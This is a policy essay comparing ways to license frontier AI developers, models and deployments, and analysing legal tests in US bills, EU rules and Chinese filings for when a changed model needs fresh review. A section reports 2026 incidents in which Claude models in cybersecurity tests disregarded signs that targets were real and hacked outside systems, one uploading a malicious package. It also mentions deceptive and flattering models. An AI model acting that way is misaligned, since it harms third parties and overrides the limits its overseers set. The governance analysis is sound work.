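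*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares the idea with the approval of medicines. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. A firm that needs approval has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would have the same incentive, so a model licence could influence the whole company.

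According to Carpenter and Ezell, this system works for medicines because several conditions hold. The regulator can identify both the product, a particular molecule, and the firm behind it. Testers mostly know what can go wrong. For example, many drugs place heavy demands on the liver, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. A clinical trial involves hospitals and outside scientists, so a firm can hardly run one unnoticed. A firm would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely, because health insurers help keep such products out of the market. Finally, the number of firms is manageable.

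Carpenter and Ezell identify four respects in which frontier AI fits approval regulation poorly:

- The regulated product is hard to define. A regulator has at least four ways to decide whether two versions are the same model, and they often give different answers.
- The harms involve Knightian uncertainty, which means that nobody can put a reliable probability on them. A regulator in April 2026 could not have estimated the chance that Mythos Preview would break HAWK.
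- The risks may be transmissible. A drug's side effects mostly harm the patient who takes it, but a harm from AI can spread to people who never used the model.
- Several firms share the work. One may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third build the scaffold.

The last of these may be the easiest to handle. Drug regulators deal with a product's sponsor, the firm that submits the application, even if another firm discovered the molecule. An AI regulator could treat a company that sells a fine-tuned model as the sponsor of that version. This would settle who has to apply, although the company would still have to repeat most of the original tests.

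Frontier AI does meet the condition about the number of firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It warns that one proposed approval requirement would have real force only if the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

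Carpenter and Ezell say approval regulation would fit AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, but they do not reject it. They expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to solve some of the problems. After approving a drug, regulators can still order further trials, collect reports of side effects and take the drug off the market. But the drug on the market is still the molecule that the firm tested, which makes those later reports much easier to interpret.

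### Licensing the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should mainly target large AI companies instead of their models. They think models are a poor basis for deciding whom the law covers, and too narrow a focus for what it then requires. They treat these as separate questions, though people often merge them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but they think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

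The operations used to train a model are also hard to count. Developers use existing models to write training data, restart failed runs from an earlier point, and try techniques that turn out to be useless. A law would have to specify which of this work counts. If two states counted differently, the same model could be regulated in one and exempt in the other. A company might also arrange its training to stay just under the limit. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

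Rules about models also miss some of the risk. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would need a licence alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models: a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that does. Together they could pose a serious risk that a separate review of each would not reveal. Boeing's separate analyses of the 737 MAX's subsystems had the same weakness.

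Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. Spending is easier for legislators to follow than the details of training. They also expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the list of leading models.

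They deliberately leave open how strict the oversight should be. At a minimum, companies would disclose how they train, test and use their models, and any dangerous abilities they find. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they describe is modelled on nuclear power, with site licences, constant inspection, security clearances and formal training for operators. A developer licence goes further than anything they endorse, but it would fit their scheme, because it would apply the intensive supervision used for reactors without requiring a fixed design.

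The main attraction for a regulator is that fewer duties depend on deciding what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The duty would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new scaffold, so the company and regulator would argue about risk rather than labels. Somebody would still have to judge what is substantial, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities would remain difficult.

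Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, while a drug company's later mistakes do not normally make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous. The bank comparison is a good one for hosted models, since the provider can weaken a filter or introduce a bug at any time. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer's later conduct does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

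### Licensing the deployment

The best argument for licensing uses is that it would give the regulator something definite to examine. Nobody can list every accident a general chatbot could cause, but if a hospital wants a system that suggests drug doses, its doctors can list the serious errors and estimate how often staff would notice them. The hospital can test the system on its own past cases, which resemble future use much more closely than a general test does. When the developer updates the model, the hospital can rerun those cases and count the dangerous errors. Several of the reactor change criteria would then be workable, because the hospital would have a baseline error rate and an agreed measure of harm.

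A regulator that already knows the field could also handle the licensing. A medical regulator understands dosing errors and would not need to assess a model's skill at hacking or mathematics. Developers could experiment freely with new models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say is the advantage that supporters of use-based rules stress most.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks arise during training, when no deployment rule would apply. If training has taught a model to deceive people, the hospital will probably not be able to tell, and the model may deceive the hospital's own staff. A deployment licence also depends on someone applying for it, which a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will not do.

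They add that use-based rules can burden far more people than rules for developers. Until March 2025, Texas legislators seriously considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required developers, distributors and most business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed these documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

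That example is a better argument against broad drafting than against deployment licences. A law could name a few uses, such as dosing patients or controlling a power grid, and leave job advertisements alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. A more basic difficulty is that legislators must name the dangerous uses in advance, and general-purpose models keep acquiring new ones. Deployment licences therefore suit uses whose harms specialists already understand. They could do little about an ability like Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, which is dangerous when used by people who would never seek a licence.

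### Models that escaped from tests

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can cause harm outside a company before any approval for public release would apply. After an OpenAI model carried out a hack, members of the US House unveiled a bill in July that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

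Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported another at Google in September.

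A licence that applied only at public release would not have covered these tests. Reactors do not have this gap, because the NRC must authorise operation before a plant starts running. An AI model already works while its developer is testing it, and it could use a dangerous ability during the same tests that reveal it.

A regulator needs test results to decide whether to approve a model, so it cannot close the gap by requiring approval before testing. It could instead set conditions for the test environment, such as requiring a developer to prove that a test network has no route to the internet before running any hacking exercise on it. Such a condition fits a developer licence because it would apply to every model the company tests, including models it never releases.

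Companies also use models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with the early versions of Mythos Preview that behaved recklessly. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had illustrated the danger with a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. A law triggered by public release would never apply to that model.

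### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what the regulator would approve.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to a model licence. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well a developer controls risk, would run the tests instead of government staff. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving,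 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) for putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

The effect of requiring approval at release depends largely on whether an update counts as a release. If every major update counted, OpenAI would have needed five approvals for GPT-4o in about a year. If updates didn't count, it could have released the flattering version under the original approval.

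The SAFE AI Act combines supervision of the company with tests of its models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed in December. Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments as a reason for the bill. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among its sponsors, said companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

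Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Evaluators stationed in a company would be much more likely to notice a small update than officials who wait for an application, and they would be closer to internal tests like the ones that went wrong in 2026.

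The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A model licence could not easily limit capability growth, because a regulator has to follow a company across successive models to measure it. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim's group considers its biggest problem. By comparison, customers could use Gemini 3.7 Flash for only eight weeks.

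The FRONTIER Act regulates developers in tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, and Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version gives these thresholds and duties:

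| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
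| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Keep an IVO for continuous assessment |

The bill measures the sums over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies, so the large tier's $1 billion averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. A company enters the lowest tier by training a model above the threshold, but the bill then regulates mostly what the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought combining a model-based trigger with company-level regulation could be a sensible intermediate step.

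None of the tiers is a licence, because a developer would not need permission to train or release a model. A company that substantially updated its model would have to publish a new report, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set the criteria for a substantial update. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, supports the bill because he thinks writing perfect rules and freezing them will not work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers.

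Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a remarkable shift. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws.

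The largest companies have made voluntary commitments. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the companies have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The commitments apply to companies rather than to particular models, and a company that breaks them does not lose a licence.

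### Five events under each licence

The three kinds of licence differ most when something changes after approval. In the table, the model licence requires approval only before public release, as the MONITOR Act would.

| Event | Developer licence | Model licence | Deployment licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The developer follows its approved procedure, and inspectors can check the records | The developer needs new approval if the update counts as a new model | The business using the model must test its service again, if it knows about the update |
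| A third party fine-tunes the model | The licence covers a fine-tuning service run by the developer, but probably not an outside firm | The outside firm needs approval for its version | The licence covers the new version if someone offers it for a licensed use |
| The weights leak | The regulator can demand better security beforehand and penalise the developer afterwards | The regulator can withdraw approval, but the thief keeps the copy | The regulator can stop businesses that openly use the copy for a licensed purpose |
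| Someone finds a new capability | The developer must report it and check its other models | The regulator can reopen the approval, if someone tells it | The finding matters only if it affects the approved use |
| The developer uses the model internally | The licence covers internal use | The licence does not apply | The licence applies only if the law lists that internal use |

A developer licence handles updates best if the company's procedures are good. Under a model licence, the regulator must either review a stream of small updates or exempt most of them. A hospital with a deployment licence can run the test best suited to its own purposes, but it may not find out when an update makes testing necessary.

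A developer licence is weakest when outsiders fine-tune a model. A firm that makes a contract-drafting tool from an open-weight model will usually spend far less than any threshold for needing a licence. A model licence would cover the firm in principle, but regulators would have to approve a huge number of mostly harmless versions. A deployment licence could focus on the few versions used for sensitive work.

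None of the licences helps much after a leak, but the security conditions in a developer licence can cover training methods and unfinished models as well as released weights.

When someone discovers a new capability, a developer licence could let the regulator deal with all of a company's models at once. If a company found that a new scaffold made one model much better at attacking encryption, the same scaffold would probably help its other models. The regulator could require the company to test them all with the scaffold, whereas under a model licence it might have to reopen each approval separately.

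### Objections to licensing developers

Critics worry that developer licences would favour the companies that already lead. A large company can pay for lawyers, auditors and security staff more easily than a new one can, and it can lobby legislators over the rules. For example, Anthropic, a leading developer, had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026. The commentator Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and served the company's business interests.

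The usual reply is that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this would reduce the burden on small companies and the pressure towards market concentration. The reply is reasonably convincing about costs, since a company spending $1 billion a year on research can afford auditors, but it does not address the point about lobbying. However, Hashim complained that the draft was too weak, not that it would keep rivals out, and an incumbent can also lobby to weaken rules about models or uses.

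A sharp threshold would impose every duty on a growing company at once, though tiers would make the increase more gradual. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

Another objection is that a company with testing procedures can still release a bad model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A regulator that examined only procedures might also depend too much on the developer to point out important changes, as the FAA depended on Boeing with MCAS.

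Supporters can reply that a developer licence could cover more than procedures. The regulator could also test models at random, demand extra tests after an incident, and require approval for an unusually large increase in capability. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do something similar. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one that depends on a new market of private assessors. These powers would make the developer licence considerably stronger, but they would also bring back part of the model licence, including the problem of deciding which models need separate review.

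Closer inspection exposes a company's secrets to more outsiders. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier federal proposal could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version of FRONTIER would let developers redact trade secrets from their published reports, while an IVO could see the full records. Redaction would keep the secrets from the public and competitors, but each additional person with access is still a possible source of leaks.

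The hardest objection to answer is that small firms would not be covered. The Great American AI Act applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER dropped that condition for its lowest tier, so a small company that trained a very large model would at least have to publish reports. But a company that spent $2 billion on development and sold almost nothing would stay in that tier and avoid the yearly audit, because the higher tiers also require revenue, even though a developer that keeps its best model for internal use might be in this position.

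Companies that fine-tune published weights are even harder to license, because no sensible spending threshold would catch them. Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears at a licensed company could soon be available to people who need no licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to find its weaknesses. A developer licence could help if it required the company to report a dangerous ability early, because infrastructure operators would then have a few months to prepare.

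## Legal tests for when a changed model needs a new review

A regulator that licenses developers has fewer decisions to make about what counts as a new model, but still has some. Legislators have already written several tests for changed models. Some determine who becomes responsible for a model after someone alters it, and others determine when the responsible company must reassess the model or publish a new report.

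### The European Union's test for AI systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems are strictest for uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

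Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally give the new one the information it needs.

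Like the reactor rule 10 CFR 50.59, this test compares a change with a document that describes the approved product. It works reasonably well for a system with one purpose. Redesigning the recruitment software's menus is unlikely to affect anything in the assessment, while a customer who starts using the software to choose whom to dismiss has changed its purpose. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare a change with, and the Act's definition covers only systems, not models.

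### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model in principle becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

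The guidelines use computing power as the practical indicator of a significant change. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

A company that fine-tunes this model with 10²⁰ operations is below the line by a factor of 100,000. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if the model had 100 billion weights, 10²⁰ operations would cover about 170 million tokens, which is still a fair amount of fine-tuning. Training it on the flawed code that made GPT-4o misbehave, roughly 3 million tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one five-millionth of the line. To reach the line, the company would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens.

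A modifier who doesn't know how much computing power it took to train the original model uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models (a third of 10²³).

The Commission had good reason to set the line high, since a low one would have turned thousands of small firms into model providers. A firm below the line may still have duties under the rules for systems. If it fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants, for example, the high-risk requirements apply however little computing power it used. But a firm that fine-tunes a model to write malware, or accidentally weakens the model's refusals, could stay outside both sets of rules.

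The guidelines treat the original developer differently, counting everything it does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's five updates to GPT-4o would probably all count as one model. The developer does not have to start again with each version, but its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues. If the developer of the example model spent 10²⁴ operations on further training, it would remain responsible for the result, whereas an outside company that did the same would not become a provider.

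### When a European model report needs updating

Treating every version as one model does not settle when the developer has to repeat its assessment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, deals with this for models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a model report, which includes their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

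The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The cause could be further training, new tools, more computing time for each answer, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate. If a planned change would undermine the justification, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the change available. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

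This test could cover a discovery like the HAWK attack, in which nobody had changed the model's weights. The computing power spent on training would be irrelevant in such a case. But the test works only if the developer recognises that its justification no longer holds. OpenAI's tests generally looked good before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so the company could have concluded in good faith that no new report was necessary.

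### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Two companies following their own frameworks could therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of change.

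New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 closely resemble the Californian law. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three with an earlier federal proposal and found that their rules on transparency reports largely agree. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They differ more in how officials can revise the details. California provides for regular recommendations on whether to update the law's main definitions, while New York lets officials write rules.

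Letting developers set the criteria has some advantages while nobody knows which changes matter most. Companies can revise their criteria quickly, and outsiders can compare the published versions. But a company that wants to avoid a report has a reason to define minor changes broadly, and an outsider would often need internal test results to challenge that definition.

### Two meanings of modification in the FRONTIER Act

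Unlike the Californian law, the original FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, defines a substantial modification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are releasing a model's weights, adding a feature and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

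The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it arises from the model helping someone develop a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The same phrase appears in the definition of a frontier model, where it seems to mean something else. A developer deciding whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model's attempts earn rewards.) The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are substantial modifications, although both change the weights rather than how the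 model is deployed. Publishing the weights changes how the model is deployed but involves no training, so it would add no training operations to the count.

The difference matters when a provider retrains a hosted chatbot and keeps its name, features and customers the same. The retraining looks like a substantial modification under the frontier-model definition, but it may not be one under the definition that determines when a report is due, because the provider offers the chatbot as before. On this narrow reading, the bill would require a report when OpenAI added a risky new tool to GPT-4o but not when it replaced the model's weights.

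A regulator could avoid this result by calling each retrained version a new model, since new models need reports too, but the bill does not define "new". The regulator could also argue that serving different weights is a significant change in deployment, because the bill introduces its three examples with "such as" and not as a complete list. Either argument might succeed, but a developer facing a penalty of up to $1 million a day would have a reasonable case against it.

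The conflict may be a drafting accident. California's definition of a frontier model has a nearly identical list, but it ends with "other material modifications". The FRONTIER bill reserves "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework, so its drafters needed another adjective for changes to models, and they chose one that was already defined differently elsewhere in the bill.

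The computing-power count is also unclear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a firm uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune a model whose original training took 2 × 10²⁶. If the firm must include the original training in its count, it has trained a frontier model and must publish a report. If it counts only its own operations, it is a million times below the threshold. The bill refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but does not say whether the same developer must have trained the earlier model.

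The drafters used much broader wording for emergency orders. An order against a model would also cover any version produced by changing its weights, including by fine-tuning or merging, unless the order provided otherwise. This wording avoids arguments about whether a change is substantial, but it would be far too broad as a trigger for new reports, because every trivial adjustment would require one.

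### The 180-day deadline for criteria

Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for substantial modifications. The earlier Great American AI Act would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to set such criteria but not required it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The deadline is an improvement for developers who want to know which modifications count as substantial. But it may be hard to meet, because in the same 180 days the Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the licensing rules for IVOs and create ways to report incidents and catastrophic risks.

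The regulations would also have to go through the normal public notice and comment process. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does very little to establish the body responsible for this work. The bill sets no later starting date for transparency reports, so they would apparently be due from enactment, even though the criteria could arrive six months later.

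The criteria would be most useful if they stated whether replacing the weights behind an unchanged product counts as a change in deployment. They could also list features that always need an assessment, such as tools that let a model act on outside computer systems. But the criteria must fit the definition that Congress enacts. If a court decided that "how such model is deployed" excluded ordinary retraining, the Under Secretary could not override that reading by regulation.

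Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The full text will show whether the two conflicting definitions remain. Hashim and colleagues describe her revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The definition would therefore mainly affect reports and assessments. It would matter more under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release.

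The July text's rules for very large developers partly make up for its narrow definition. The IVO that assesses such a company must submit a supplemental report if it decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. New information, unexpected capabilities or material changes to the model can each lead to this decision, even if deployment has not changed.

The IVO has seven days to submit this report after reaching its conclusion. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the government its response, together with the IVO's opinion of that response, so the whole process can take four weeks. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to the company's "model, system, or operations", a phrase that covers more than the definition of a modified model.

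Smaller frontier developers would not have an IVO watching for such changes. A company with $4 billion in revenue, too little for the highest tier, could retrain its model every month and, on the narrow reading, publish no new transparency report. If it met the thresholds for a large developer, it would still need a yearly audit, but that audit checks whether the company follows its own safety framework.

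### Ball's rule for fine-tuned models

Dean Ball, who wrote the case for company-level regulation with Ramakrishnan, proposed a simpler rule for who is responsible for a changed model. His draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would make anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the resulting model, with no minimum amount of computing power. A firm that fine-tunes with 10²⁰ operations would be a developer, although it would fall far below the European threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

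Under Ball's draft, becoming a developer would by itself create few duties. A company would have to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. Most firms that adapt other companies' models would spend much less, so the draft could identify such a firm as the developer without requiring any safety tests from it.

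A separate rule in the draft would reach some small firms by requiring developers of language models designed mainly for children to publish a description of how the model should behave, including its fixed limits and the safety measures for minors. A company that fine-tuned another firm's model into a school tutor would have to publish one, however little it spent. It would have to update the description at least once a year and before any material change to the model's features or intended use. The public could also see earlier versions and a log of the main changes.

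Ball mostly lets large developers decide when to run new evaluations. Each developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides that a model or system has changed enough to need new evaluations and another look at the safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission could then define substantial modification more precisely and set criteria for when updated evaluations are necessary. This resembles California's approach, with a regulator able to step in if companies set their criteria too loosely.

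Ball also wants courts to consider who had material control over a system when it caused harm. A company has material control only if it has both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in that setting. If a developer published weights and a tutoring company later fine-tuned them, the court would have reason to look first at the tutoring company. The draft does not presume that either is liable, and it leaves the burden of proof unchanged. It relies on lawsuits because Ball thinks ordinary liability law suits fast-changing technology better than licensing does. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the draft does not directly require a small firm to test beforehand.

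### Updating a filing in China

Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, providers must file information about their algorithms, including a self-assessment, if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. If the filed information changes, the provider must update it within ten working days. The 2023 interim measures for generative AI apply the same procedure to generative services of this kind.

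This rule gives officials a clear date to count from, but it measures change against the filing rather than the model's behaviour. If a provider retrained a chatbot and every entry in its filing remained accurate, the rule would not require an update. The provider can also make a change before reporting it, whereas the European code requires a developer to finish its new assessment before releasing a change that undermines the old one. China has separate requirements for security assessments, so a company that meets the ten-day deadline may not have met all its duties.

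### How four kinds of test handle six changes

Legislators can base a test on computing power, deployment, capability or risk. The table applies simplified versions of these tests to six changes. The computing-power test requires a review if a change uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. The deployment test requires one if the company significantly changes how it offers the model. The capability test requires one if the changed model reaches a fixed score on a test of some dangerous skill, and the risk test requires one if the reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold.

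| Change | Computing power | Deployment | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm fine-tunes a model on flawed code, which makes it misbehave on other subjects | No review | Probably no review | Probably no review | Review, if the firm notices |
| OpenAI makes GPT-4o flatter its users | Almost certainly no review | No review on a narrow reading | No review | Review only after the problem appears |
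| A developer publishes the weights of a hosted model | No review | Review | No review | Probably review |
| A new scaffold lets an unchanged model break encryption | No review | Review only if the company offers the scaffold | Review, if someone tests for this skill | Review, once the developer learns of it |
| A company adds a calendar to its chatbot | No review | Possibly review | No review | No review |
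| A company uses half the original computing power to improve translation | Review | No review | No review | No review |

The computing-power test misses all four of the dangerous changes in the table and catches the long but harmless training run. A much lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous fine-tunes, but also many harmless ones. Computing power is a better guide to which original models deserve attention than to which later changes are dangerous.

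Even that use becomes less reliable as developers find more efficient training methods. The July FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to consider such progress when setting the 10²⁶ threshold. More efficient training would normally be a reason to lower the threshold, but the text only allows the office to raise it.

The deployment test works best just before a company publishes a model's weights, since that decision is irreversible and easy to predict. It works poorly for detecting changes inside a familiar product. Because products constantly gain features, the FRONTIER definition covers only changes that make a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. This avoids a review of every new feature, such as a calendar, but it is partly circular, because a company has to think about the risk before it can know whether the law requires it to assess the risk.

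A capability test addresses the danger more directly, and it can apply even if nobody has altered the model. Ball's draft includes a version of this test. When a model first reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, the draft treats this as a critical safety incident, and the developer's framework must include procedures for responding. But some harmful changes do not involve a new ability. GPT-4o could already flatter people before April 2025, and a model that gives malicious advice after fine-tuning may have had the necessary knowledge before. A regulator would therefore also need to test how often the model behaves badly.

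The risk test covers the widest range of problems, but it also leaves the most room for disagreement because it depends on what the developer knows and how honestly the developer interprets it. A company under pressure to release an update might decide that the update weakened its safety case but did not materially undermine it. An outside assessor can make that harder, but only if the assessor knows about the update.

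### Checking the tests

The deployment test is the easiest for outsiders to check when the change is public, such as when a developer publishes weights or adds web search. To check computing power, a regulator can inspect the developer's training records, but it usually has no such records for an unknown company that fine-tunes downloaded weights. Even an honest modifier may have to use the European fallback because the original developer has not published how much computing power it used.

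Checking capability takes more work, and a negative result depends on how hard the tester tried. Checking risk takes longer still, since the reviewer has to judge an argument that may include test results, safeguards and assumptions about users. If every small update needed this review, reviewers would soon fall behind.

Using the legal tests in order would therefore make sense. A change to a model's weights, tools or availability could trigger a short set of tests on the model, and a worrying result could trigger a full risk review. The company would also need to reopen the review when it learned of a new capability, even if it had changed nothing.

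### Dividing one large change into small ones

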